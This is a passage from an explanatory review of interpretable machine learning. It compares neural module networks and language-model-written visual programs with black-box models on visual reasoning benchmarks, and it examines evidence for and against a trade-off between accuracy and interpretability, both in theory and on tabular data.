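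The tree answered almost every question correctly, even in the hardest version. The chain did barely better than guessing. Of the black-box models, FiLM had an average error of 34.7% and MAC 13.7%. MAC's error varied widely between runs, and was only about 0.5% in three of the 15. In those three, one of MAC's repeated cells focused on the first character and another on the second, so MAC generalised well when it happened to learn a division of labour similar to the tree's.

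When the training data included all pairs of characters, FiLM and MAC had errors below 1%, and the chain also learned the task easily. The tree's advantage depended on how much the test questions differed from the training questions. This advantage shrank gradually as the researchers added partners, but with 18 partners per character, some runs of FiLM and MAC still had errors of about 2%.

The chain probably failed because its modules came to depend on each other. Suppose all training questions about A also involve B. The A module can then learn to pass on the positions of Bs and discard everything else. If a test question is about A and C, the C module receives a feature map that may no longer contain the C. The C module was also never trained on the A module's output, so it may misinterpret it.

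A third design supports this explanation. Bahdanau and colleagues kept the chain but gave the image features to every module, and this network did about as well as the black boxes. Each module could find its own character but still had to work with unfamiliar outputs from the module before it.

Some biases in the training data can lower a network's accuracy even when its layout is correct. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) made SQOOP harder by removing the other characters from the images, so that each character appeared only next to its one partner. The best tree network's accuracy on new pairs fell from almost 100% to 88.5%, which was still higher than FiLM's 77% and MAC's 66%.

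### When the network has to learn its layout

The tree's designers knew in advance that each character should have its own module. Bahdanau and colleagues also tested whether a network could discover this by itself. They let it mix the two layouts, with p as the probability of the tree:

P(yes) = p × P(yes, using the tree) + (1 − p) × P(yes, using the chain)

Training could adjust p together with the modules, but the result depended mostly on p's initial value. The table gives the error on unseen pairs for two kinds of module. One has separate filters for each word, like those of Johnson and colleagues, and the other shares most of its weights between words, like the `find` module of Hu and colleagues.

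| Initial probability of the tree | Separate filters, 1 partner | Shared filters, 1 partner | Separate filters, 18 partners | Shared filters, 18 partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.9% | 47.5% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Networks that started with a low probability of using the tree mostly continued to use the chain. The chain can also learn to answer the training questions, so training on final answers did little to shift these networks toward the tree. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that a starting probability as high as 0.1 would be unlikely on a harder task, which would have far more than two possible layouts.

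A poor layout did much less harm when each character had more partners. With 18 partners per character, networks with shared filters that started at 0.1 still almost never used the tree, but their error fell from 47.5% to 5.1%.

In another experiment, the tree was fixed but the network learned which words should reach each module. With one partner per character, the average error was 27.2%, twice that of MAC. This is understandable, because if A always comes with B in training, a module can receive a blurred mixture of both words without causing errors. With two partners, nine of ten runs were nearly perfect, compared with one in ten for MAC. So the partly learned modular structure overtook the black box when the data was only slightly more varied.

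### New kinds of programs

In CoGenT and SQOOP, the test questions are about new combinations of objects, but their programs have the same form as those in training. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested questions whose programs have a new form. CLEVR has phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube" and questions that compare two objects, but it never uses such phrases in those questions. The CLOSURE benchmark has seven kinds of question that combine CLEVR's constructions in ways that CLEVR does not.

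An opaque module network of the kind Johnson and colleagues designed often did badly on these questions, even when given the correct program. This is a serious failure for a design meant to let people recombine modules freely. Learned program generators also made more errors on the new questions, which lowered accuracy even for Neural-Symbolic VQA, despite its near-perfect score on CLEVR.

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the problem was the large feature map each module passes on. With thousands of numbers available, a module can produce outputs that work only with the modules it is usually connected to and are useless in a new arrangement. They therefore designed a module that returns a single vector and receives the image features directly.

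The new modules averaged 94.4% accuracy across the seven kinds of question, compared with 73.8% for the old ones. Accuracy rose most, from 44.8% to 91.5%, on counting questions that join two descriptions with "or", such as "cubes or cylinders that are the same size as the red object".

The vector has 128 numbers, fewer than the 196 in a 14×14 mask, but a person can't read it. Masks limit communication between modules about as much, so they might bring some of the same benefit, but Bahdanau and colleagues didn't test a network that passes masks. The new modules' direct access to the image may also explain part of the gain, as it did for the chain on SQOOP.

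### How finely to divide the work

A designer who knows the steps of a task must still decide how many each module should handle. D'Amario and colleagues compared three choices: one module for all the steps, one for each group of related steps, such as those about colour, and one for each step, such as finding red. They varied this in the image encoder (which prepares the image features), the modules in the middle, and the final classifier. All the module networks received correct programs.

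The main experiments used images of handwritten digits that also varied in colour, size and brightness, with 450 possible combinations. Every design was close to 100% accurate on combinations from the training data, but accuracy on new combinations differed by as much as 15 points between designs. One module for everything did worst, and one module per group did better than one per step. Dividing the image encoder helped more than dividing the later stages.

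Grouped modules still did better than modules for individual steps when D'Amario and colleagues used ten times as many images of the same combinations. The extra images did not improve accuracy on new combinations. This suggests that modules for individual steps don't do worse just because each gets fewer training examples.

The cube module described earlier suggests why a divided image encoder helps. If all modules share one encoder, the features they receive may already mix colour and shape. An encoder used only for shape questions gains less from representing colour, although it can still learn to use colour as a clue to shape.

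D'Amario and colleagues then gave the vector-passing network separate image encoders and tested it on CoGenT and CLOSURE. The CLOSURE column shows the average over the seven kinds of question.

| Network | CoGenT, old pairs | CoGenT, new pairs | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules that pass feature maps | 97.9% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| Modules that pass vectors | 98.0% | 73.2% | 94.4% |
| Modules that pass vectors, grouped image encoders | 94.4% | 77.3% | 80.6% |

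Grouped encoders raised accuracy by four points on new pairs of colour and shape, but lowered it by almost four points on old pairs and by 14 points on new kinds of programs. D'Amario and colleagues suggest that a network with more separate parts can be assembled in more ways, so a new program may produce a network less like any in training.

The CoGenT results also cast doubt on whether modular structure alone helps with new pairs. On 11 of 13 question types, FiLM, a black box that receives no programs, did better than the vector-passing module network with a single encoder. On questions about an object's shape, which were the hardest, FiLM and MAC scored about 36% and the single-encoder module network scored 40%. Grouped encoders raised the module network's score to 52%, still far below the accuracy on most other questions.

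Modules can also change how much a network benefits from additional data. In *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, Ruis and Lake (2022) divided a language task in a synthetic environment into parts such as perception and navigation, and added artificial training examples. Their modular network used these examples well, improving exact matches by 70% and 40% over the best earlier systems on two tests. But they still found generalisation very difficult in this controlled setting.

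### Photographs and fixed sets of modules

Designers can't foresee every step that questions about photographs will require. *ViperGPT* gives the example of a picture of two children and eight muffins, with the question of how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. A network with CLEVR's modules could count the muffins and the children, but it has no module for division and no way to learn from the word "fair" that it should divide.

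Other words are hard to assign to any module. In "What object is the man sitting on?", an example from Mascharka and colleagues, the man and the object each occupy a region of the image, but "sitting" doesn't. A designer could add modules for sitting, wearing, holding and many other relations, but each would have fewer training examples than the last. The network for DROP avoided this problem by using a direct-answer module, which made its other modules less faithful.

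Trained module networks also relied on correct programs, but according to *ViperGPT*, researchers couldn't collect these on a large scale for photographs. Large language models offered a solution because they can write programs without training on the task.

### Programs written by language models

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, which gives the language model GPT-3 a few example instructions paired with programs and has it write a program for a new instruction. The program calls existing vision models. VisProg needs no training on the task and displays the intermediate results so that a person can check them.

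A typical VisProg program finds an object, cuts it out of the image, and asks a question about the cut-out. The following is a simplified version of a program for a question about a photograph of a building:

```
box    = LOC(image, "large door")
part   = CROP(image, box)
answer = VQA(part, "What kind of material is used to make the large door?")
```

`LOC` is an object detector, and `VQA` is a black-box model that answers questions about images. A person can check whether the box `LOC` draws surrounds the door. But `VQA` receives the entire original question, so the black-box model still does the hard part, which is recognizing the material.

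ViperGPT works in a similar way, but its language model writes ordinary Python. For the muffins, the program finds and counts the muffins and the children, then divides eight by two. It can also query a language model for general knowledge, such as whether a drink contains alcohol. The program can therefore use a much larger range of steps than a fixed set of trained modules allows.

The table shows some of *ViperGPT*'s 2023 results. GQA has multi-step questions about photographs, OK-VQA has questions that require outside knowledge, and RefCOCO tests whether a system can find the object that a phrase describes. Neither ViperGPT nor the single models in the table had trained on these tasks.

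| Task | ViperGPT | Single model used in ViperGPT | Best trained model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 48.1% | BLIP-2, 44.7% | 72.1% |
| OK-VQA | 51.9% | BLIP-2, 45.9% | 58.8% |
| RefCOCO | 72.0% | GLIP, 55.0% | 94.0% |

The paper concludes that interpretability "aids performance rather than hindering it". ViperGPT outperformed the single models in the table, but it was 24 points below the best trained model on GQA. The 17-point gain on RefCOCO is plausible, since the object detector GLIP works from short noun phrases, and a program can add operations such as sorting the detected objects from left to right. But ViperGPT also used other vision models on this task, so some of the gain may come from them.

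### How much the programs contributed

ViperGPT lost its average advantage over BLIP-2 when Khandelwal and colleagues gave it the same modules for every task. The results for individual benchmarks show where programs still helped. A language model judged whether each free-form answer meant the same as the correct one, so these scores differ from those in the previous table.

| Benchmark | Type of question | BLIP-2 alone | ViperGPT |
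|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | basic perception | 64.8% | 63.9% |
| GQA | several steps | 51.1% | 52.6% |
| OK-VQA | outside knowledge | 59.5% | 57.1% |
| A-OKVQA, free-form | common sense and knowledge | 63.5% | 61.7% |
| A-OKVQA, multiple choice | common sense and knowledge | 26.2% | 52.9% |
| ScienceQA, multiple choice | school science | 37.0% | 36.0% |

Programs raised accuracy by 1.5 points on GQA, whose questions were written to require several steps, and lowered it by 0.9 to 2.4 points on the other three free-form benchmarks. This fits the results from artificial data, where modular structure helped if it matched the structure of the task.

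ViperGPT's gain of almost 27 points over BLIP-2 on multiple-choice A-OKVQA probably has little to do with breaking down questions. BLIP-2 answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in free form but only 26.2% when it had to choose an option, so it must have been bad at choosing. In the multiple-choice test, BLIP-2 picked the option it gave the highest probability, whereas a separate language model matched ViperGPT's answer to the nearest option. That matching step could account for most of the difference.

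Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether the steps had to form a program. In their alternative, a language model asks BLIP-2 one follow-up question at a time in English and then gives a final answer. They compared it with a version of ViperGPT that could call only BLIP-2. On GQA, the two scored almost the same, 47.7% and 47.8%. Programs did better on OK-VQA, 53.8% to 45.1%, and English questions did better on ScienceQA, 64.6% to 47.7%. The researchers found no pattern in which questions suited which method.

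ViperGPT also became less reliable on tasks that its designers had not prepared for. Only 1–2% of its programs failed to run on VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA, compared with 14% and 21% on the multiple-choice versions of A-OKVQA and ScienceQA. The individual modules may work on any photograph, but the language model also has to combine them correctly for an unfamiliar kind of question.

### The same vision-language model with and without programs

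These scores are out of date, because vision-language models have improved a great deal since BLIP-2. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) made a more useful comparison in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, because they tested one newer model, the small vision-language model InternVL1.5-2B, in both roles. In one, it answered each question directly from the whole image. In the other, it served as the `VQA` module in VisProg, alongside a separate object detector.

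The researchers tested both versions on GQA and on questions about photographs from another collection, Open Images. They then trained both versions on GQA only and repeated the tests.

| How the model was used | GQA | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, before training | 63.2% | 41.0% |
| In VisProg, before training | 56.3% | 40.6% |
| Directly, after training on GQA | 64.6% | 42.7% |
| In VisProg, after training within programs on GQA | 58.0% | 44.7% |

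Using VisProg's programs lowered accuracy on GQA by 6.9 points before training and 6.6 points after. The vision-language model was the same with and without programs, so the loss must come from how VisProg divides up the questions and passes on the results. The loss might be larger or smaller with larger models. Modular networks also scored below their black-box counterpart on NLVR2.

On Open Images, which is unlike the training data, direct use was slightly better before training, but the modular system was two points ahead after training on GQA. Wan and colleagues explain that different datasets often share the same small steps. A person near a menu and a smiling woman may appear in very different photographs and questions, but in both cases the modular system's program crops the image to one person and identifies what that person is wearing.

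They also trained the model directly on GQA and then placed it in VisProg. This version scored 43.5% on Open Images, compared with 42.7% for direct use and 44.7% for training within programs. Using programs seems to have helped in both testing and training, though differences of about one point could easily be due to chance.

### Where the steps lose accuracy

Wan and colleagues inspected 100 examples from each of three datasets and found that most of VisProg's errors came from the vision models and very few from incorrect programs. Language models have thus largely solved the layout problem that held back module networks in 2015 and 2017, at least for the fairly short programs in these datasets.

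The remaining problem is that an error in one step usually ruins the answer. One question was whether a photograph showed a laptop or a chair made of plastic. VisProg cut out each object and checked separately whether it was plastic. For the laptop, the `VQA` module gave "no" a probability of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30, although the correct answer was "yes". VisProg kept only the "no", so the later steps couldn't take the module's uncertainty into account. An end-to-end model doesn't have to produce a single intermediate answer.

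Keeping only the top result also prevents ordinary training, just as choosing a single layout did in the 2017 end-to-end network. Wan and colleagues solved this by keeping all the probabilities during training. If the detector proposes several boxes for an object, the probability of an answer becomes

P(answer) = Σₖ P(box k) × P(answer, given the image in box k)

For a question with "or", the program combines the probabilities for the two objects:

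P(yes) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If the laptop has a probability of 0.30 and the chair has, say, 0.20, the result is 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.44. Training can now raise both probabilities until the system gives the right answer. After training, the `VQA` module gave "yes" a probability of 0.99 for the laptop. The method needs only final answers as labels, so it doesn't guarantee that the boxes are right, for the same reasons as in earlier module networks.

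This training still helps when some of the programs are wrong. With BLIP, an older vision-language model, it raised VisProg's score on GQA from 51.0% to 54.7%. When the researchers deliberately damaged 20% of the training programs, the score still reached 54.6%, and with 50% damaged it reached 53.6%. Correct layouts matter less here than on SQOOP, probably because the vision models can already perform their tasks before this training begins.

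Better vision models don't necessarily improve the whole system, although *ViperGPT* claimed that any improvement in a module would do so directly. Wan and colleagues replaced the detector and the vision-language model in VisProg with newer ones. Before they applied their training method, accuracy on GQA was 56.2%, almost the same as the earlier 56.3%. Their training raised it to 58.8%, still below the 63.2% that the older vision-language model achieved without programs or extra training.

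Relevant training data affected accuracy far more than modular structure did. Training on GQA raised the modular system's accuracy on Open Images by 4.1 points, to 44.7%. When Wan and colleagues trained the system on Open Images, its accuracy reached 85.1%.

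## Must an interpretable model be less accurate in general?

Interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. Requiring interpretability rules out some models, and the best of those that remain may be less accurate. But a good model is easier to learn from limited data when there are fewer to choose from, so the interpretable model can end up more accurate. With tables of meaningful measurements, such as age, income or blood pressure, good interpretable models usually come close to the best black boxes. With photographs and sound recordings, where a single number in the data means nothing to a person, black boxes have had a larger advantage.

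### The curve and its copies

According to *Disciplining Deliberation*, statisticians were discussing a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability by 1999. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that the easiest models to interpret are rarely the most accurate. He also noted that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well, which critics of the trade-off later used in their own argument.

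In August 2016 DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI. The announcement contained a graph in which accuracy falls as explainability rises, which became the usual picture of the trade-off.

Surveys of the field repeated the idea. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) takes the trade-off as given and looks for ways to reduce it. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) draw their own version of the curve in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, with rule sets, decision trees and linear models at the low-accuracy end and deep neural networks at the high-accuracy end. They add that the curve applies to complex problems, and that simple models are competitive on simpler ones.

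The surveys don't even agree on how explainable or accurate each type of model is. *Explainable AI over the Internet of Things (IoT)* (2022) lists random forests among the more explainable and less accurate models. Other researchers use them as an example of an accurate black box. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, so a person can read any one tree but can't easily take in all of them together.

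*Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, says that complex models can be more accurate if the true relationship is complex and there is enough varied data to learn it, but that they are not necessarily more accurate on structured data with meaningful features.

### Rudin's objections

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called the DARPA graph fictional. Its axes have no units, and it isn't based on data. It looks like a comparison of several algorithms on one dataset, but Rudin says that such comparisons rarely produce a smooth curve when the features are meaningful. A researcher could create one by removing parts of a complex model. Rudin also questions the fairness of comparing CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018, since comparing methods from different periods would exaggerate the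 accuracy gap.

Rudin writes that when each feature in the data already means something to a person, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, or decision lists, which are ordered if-then rules. Tuning a single algorithm can change its accuracy more than switching to another algorithm. She adds that reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, which encourages researchers to tune their own method carefully and its competitors badly.

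*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, supports the point about tuning. It rates models with the Elo system from chess, in which a higher-rated model wins more of its comparisons. LightGBM, which builds a long series of small decision trees, is rated 1450 after tuning and 1532 when several tuned versions are combined. This 82-point gain is more than twice the 37-point gap between the combined version and RealMLP, a neural network rated 1569. But all of these models are black boxes, so the ratings don't measure how much less accurate an interpretable model would be.

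Rudin also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets, inspection results and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Because the researchers could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and correcting these improved accuracy significantly. The most accurate models they found used only a few meaningful features.

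Entrants in a 2018 competition on credit data from FICO had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on this data. One of them, from a team that included Rudin, won a special prize.

Rudin's best-known example is weaker evidence than it seems. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, and it needs more than 130 pieces of information. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. But COMPAS is not a product of machine learning, and Rudin believes that people could understand it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret formula had no advantage, but it doesn't show whether a complex model would have one. Studies she cites on machine learning models for the same task are more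 relevant, and they found interpretable and standard methods about equally accurate.

Most of these examples come from Rudin's own work in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance. She says she has never encountered a high-stakes problem in those fields that required a complete black box, but she accepts that one could exist.

### Best models and learned models

Dziugaite and Ben-David explain how the same demand for interpretability can raise accuracy in one case and lower it in another. Let F be the full set of models that training may choose from, and let I be the subset that people judge to be interpretable. R(h) is the error rate of model h on new cases. R*(F) and R*(I) are the lowest error rates that any model in each set achieves. If training selects the model f from F and the model i from I, the accuracy cost of interpretability is

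R(i) − R(f) = [R*(I) − R*(F)] + [(R(i) − R*(I)) − (R(f) − R*(F))]

The first bracket compares the best models in the two sets. It can't be negative, because every model in I is also in F. The second bracket compares how far training falls short of the best model in each set. With limited data, training can pick a model that fits chance patterns, and a larger set contains more such models. The second bracket can therefore be negative, and if it is negative enough to outweigh the first, the interpretable model is more accurate.

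An invented example shows both results. A hospital wants to predict who will benefit from a treatment, and it sorts patients into 1,000 equally common types. In 900 types, 80% of patients benefit, and in the other 100, only 20% do. The interpretable set contains two rules, "everyone benefits" and "no one benefits". The full set contains every possible table with one prediction for each type, including the two tables that match these rules by making the same prediction for every type.

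The best table predicts a benefit for the 900 types and none for the other 100. It is wrong for 20% of patients. The better rule, "everyone benefits", is wrong for 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. The first bracket is therefore always 6 percentage points.

The hospital doesn't know these percentages, so it has to learn from past patients. It fills in each entry of the table with the more common result among past patients of that type. If it has only one patient of each type, that patient's result is atypical 20% of the time, so one entry in five is wrong. The learned table then has an error of 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%. To choose between the two rules, the hospital can use all 1,000 patients. About 740 of them will have benefited, so it almost certainly picks the better rule.

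| Past patients per type | Error of the table | Error of the rule | First bracket | Second bracket | Cost of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 26.0% | +6.0 | −12.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 26.2% | 26.0% | +6.0 | −6.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 23.5% | 26.0% | +6.0 | −3.5 | +2.5 |
| 15 | 20.3% | 26.0% | +6.0 | −0.3 | +5.7 |

With one patient per type, the rule is six points more accurate than the table, but with 15 per type it is almost six points less accurate. Only the amount of data differs between the two cases.

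Statistical learning theory gives a general version of this result. The VC dimension of a set of models, d, is the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible combination of yes and no. It is 1,000 for the tables and 1 for the two rules. With m training examples, the difference between a model's error on the training data and on new data is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

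√((d + log(1/δ)) / m)

If we ignore the constant and the term for δ, the value with 1,000 patients is 1 for the tables and 0.03 for the rules. With 15,000 patients, it is 0.26 for the tables and 0.008 for the rules. These are upper limits for the worst model in the set, and the model that training selects may do much better.

The advantage of a small set can also disappear sooner than this formula suggests. If the full set contains an almost perfect model, the limit for that set can shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. The limit for an interpretable set without such a model doesn't shrink at this faster rate.

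The analysis applies only when one set of models contains the other. Neither Mascharka and colleagues' mask-passing network nor Johnson and colleagues' opaque engine was simply a restricted version of the other, so the best model of either design could be the more accurate one.

Dziugaite and Ben-David also describe a third source of error, which arises when training fails to find the model that fits the training data best. Stack-NMN had this problem on CLEVR when trained without expert layouts.

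### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Rudin gives a reason to expect that the first bracket will often be small. She calls the set of all models that are almost as accurate as the best one the Rashomon set. In the notation of *Disciplining Deliberation*, it is

A = { h in F : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε }

where L(h) is the error of model h on the data, h* is the best model, and ε is the loss of accuracy that people are willing to accept. If at least one interpretable model belongs to A, interpretability costs at most ε.

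Limited data can't identify one correct model, so there may be many good ones. Rudin argues that if the set of good models is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably also contains a simple model. As evidence that such sets are common, she points out that neural networks, random forests and other methods often have similar accuracy on the same data, although they work quite differently.

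This argument is about what is likely, and a large set of accurate models might not include a simple one. In the hospital example, each wrong entry in the table adds 0.06 points to the error. A table with up to 16 wrong entries is therefore within one point of the best, and there are more than 10³⁴ such tables. But the rule "everyone benefits" isn't among them, because it is wrong for 100 types, which adds six points to the error. Any two of these tables differ on at most 32 of the 1,000 types, so they lack the variety that Rudin's argument requires.

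The argument should work best when outcomes are noisy and examples are few, because many models then do about equally well. Rudin suggests that a practical sign of this is very different algorithms reaching about the same accuracy. If one kind of model is far ahead of all the others, there is less reason to expect a simple model to match it. Several very different networks did almost equally well on CLEVR, so by this sign it's not surprising that a mask-passing network could too.

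A large Rashomon set also makes interpretation less certain. Two models with the same accuracy may rely on different features, and a small change in the data can determine which one training produces. Rudin sees this as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes the same choice for models that display the effect of each feature as a curve. Several versions can predict about equally well but have different curves, so someone has to decide which version to show. Each set of curves correctly describes its own model, but possibly none of them correctly describes the world.

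### Prices that mathematics can prove

For some kinds of interpretable model, no amount of data or training can remove the cost. Generalised additive models are a good example because they are among the strongest interpretable models for tables. Such a model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A person can plot each curve separately and see, for example, how a house's predicted price changes with its age. But the effect of one feature can't depend on the value of another.

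Suppose that patients recover if they take either of two drugs, but not if they take both or neither, and that the four groups are equally large. An additive model gives each group a score and predicts recovery if the score is above some threshold. Because the model adds the effects of the two drugs, its scores always satisfy

s(neither) + s(both) = s(only A) + s(only B)

To be right about everyone, the model would need both scores on the left to be at or below the threshold and both scores on the right to be above it. The left scores would then have a smaller sum than the right scores, which is impossible because the two sums are equal. The model must therefore be wrong about at least one group, so its error is at least 25%. A slightly richer interpretable model can avoid this accuracy loss. If the designer adds a term f₁₂(x₁, x₂) for the two drugs together, the error can fall to zero, and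 a person can still read the new term as a small table with four entries.

Dziugaite and Ben-David give an example in which requiring interpretability increases computing time rather than reducing accuracy. They consider rules that output yes if every condition in at least one of three lists is true. For example, a bank might approve a loan if the applicant has a steady job and no debts, or owns a house and has savings, or has a guarantor. Such rules are easy to write down, but mathematicians have proved that no efficient algorithm can always learn one and present it in this form unless two classes of problems called RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

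The problem becomes easy if the rule may take a longer form. Any rule of this kind is equivalent to a series of "or" statements that must all be true, each with one condition from every list. For example,

(a and b) or c or d = (a or c or d) and (b or c or d)

A computer can start with every "or" statement of three conditions and cross out those that are false for at least one approved loan. With 20 true-or-false features, there are 40 possible conditions and so 40³ = 64,000 statements to check. A computer can do this quickly, but the remaining rule may contain thousands of statements.

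If the bank's decisions follow a short rule, both forms can express it perfectly, so the best models are equally accurate. The longer form needs more examples, growing roughly with n³ instead of 3n, but an efficient algorithm can find it. With limited computing time, requiring the short form may therefore produce a less accurate model, even though a perfect short one exists.

Such proofs concern the worst case, and real problems may be much easier. The algorithm behind Rudin's three-rule list looks for the list that minimises

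(share of training examples it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the examples. On the Florida data, it found the best possible list in under a minute. Older methods add one condition at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where five would have been enough. Rudin points out that when such a method does badly, it's hard to tell whether the cause is the interpretable form or the search for a good model. The early module networks had the same problem.

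In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They found that methods that search for the sparsest models took significantly longer to train, and they call this an "interpretability tax".

### Measurements on tabular data

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites early work by the statistician David Hand, which showed that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex models on a well-known collection of datasets. The remaining 10% can still matter. If guessing is wrong 40% of the time and a complex model is wrong 10% of the time, a simple model that achieves 90% of that improvement is wrong 13% of the time, which is 30% more mistakes than the complex model makes.

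In 2011, Johansson and colleagues compared transparent and black-box models on 16 classification tasks from drug research. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* reports that random forests were the most accurate black boxes and that a method called Chipper was slightly ahead of the other transparent models. On average, Chipper's accuracy was less than five percentage points below that of random forests. The difference in AUC was below 0.1. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The review calls the loss in performance a limited penalty, but a chemist who screens thousands of compounds might not want to accept it.

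Additive models have since become more competitive. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven of them with five black boxes on 20 datasets and found them about as accurate. Half the datasets were classification tasks and half were regression tasks, in which the model predicts a number. The black boxes were random forests, two kinds of boosted trees and two neural networks. Boosted trees are series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

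Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that tested both kinds of model on the same real data, covering 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more features, though this advantage narrowed over time.

The effect of dataset size fits the hospital example. With more data, the full set of models loses less accuracy to chance patterns, so the higher accuracy of its best model begins to matter. More features also allow more complicated interactions, which additive models often leave out. However, Doohan and colleagues didn't run the experiments themselves, and many of the papers described their data and networks incompletely.

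The review also leaves out the best black-box models, which a fair estimate of the loss in accuracy has to include. Most of the neural networks in it were of a basic type, and boosted trees generally do better than deep networks on tabular data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison on 300 datasets. Its additive model has a curve for every feature and a surface for every pair of features, so it can represent the two-drug example. The paper runs the model with the same settings on every dataset and ranks it against boosted trees, modern neural networks and many other methods.

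| Task | Datasets | Rank of the additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a number | 100 | 11th of 29 |
| Choose between two classes | 120 | 7th of 32 |
| Choose among several classes | 80 | 7th of 32 |

Dimitriadis and colleagues say that this puts their model in the top third. That is true for both kinds of classification, but 11th of 29 is just outside it. The ranks also don't show how much the models differ in accuracy. On average, the additive model was only slightly better than a basic neural network, but the researchers describe its results as comparable to the leading methods. So on these datasets, the interpretable model is slightly less accurate than the best black box, and little or no less accurate than a typical one.

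It is less clear how interpretable this model is. Versions without the surfaces for pairs of features were less accurate. With 20 features, a person would have to study 20 curves and 190 surfaces. The researchers judged that the plots for four datasets made sense, but they didn't test whether other people could understand them. Some surfaces also had hills and valleys where there was no data.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

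Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested how models perform when new cases differ from the training data. They took datasets with only numerical features, cut a connected region out of the middle of each, and used the cases inside it as the test set. A search algorithm placed the region to make the test as hard as possible for a simple model trained on the remaining cases. They compared their additive model with LightGBM on 22 datasets.

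Accuracy here is measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. Both models did worse on the missing regions than on ordinary test data, but LightGBM's R² fell by an average of 0.247 more than the additive model's (95% confidence interval 0.048 to 0.488). The additive model had the smaller drop on 18 of the 22 datasets.

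The average is larger than the typical advantage. Two datasets, on laptop prices and US treasury rates, account for more than half of the average, which would be about 0.10 without them. The researchers also left out datasets on which both models failed completely or were barely affected by the missing region. Still, 18 of 22 is a clear majority. A plausible reason is that smooth curves continue across a gap in the data, whereas a decision tree predicts the same value over a whole range and then jumps to another.

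An ordinary test can't show this advantage because its cases resemble the training data. The advantage may not extend to other kinds of change, such as the new pairs of colour and shape in CoGenT, where the transparent module network had no such advantage. Dimitriadis and colleagues did not test changes of that kind.

### Whether people understand the simpler model

All these studies assume from the start that certain types of model are interpretable. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* summarizes a study in which Bell and colleagues tested this assumption on public policy data. They asked people to predict what a model would do, name its most important features, and say how well they felt they understood it.

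They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But they found that supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes, and that giving people more information about a model didn't always help. The DARPA graph assigns each type of model a fixed level of explainability, and Rudin recommends certain types because people can understand them. Both sides of the dispute are making an unsafe assumption if understanding depends on the task and on what people see.

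The result resembles Hu and colleagues' finding that steps which look clearer don't reliably help people to predict a module network's errors.

### Images and other raw data

Rudin limits her strongest claim to data with meaningful features. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more for images and speech, where the data consist of pixels or sound samples, and that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision. Her usual methods also don't suit such data. A rule that uses only five features can be easy to understand if they include age and income, but not if they are the brightness of five pixels.

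For images, she therefore claims only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into a deep network without losing accuracy. They first have to decide what interpretability means for their task. Her example is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on, but harder to train.

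Neural-Symbolic VQA's success on CLEVR fits this division, because its list of objects is in effect a table of meaningful features. A photograph has no such table, so a network has to learn its own features. Results from tables of patients, loans or house prices don't show how much accuracy a network would lose if those learned features were made readable.

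## What accuracy do image classifiers lose when they are built to be interpretable?

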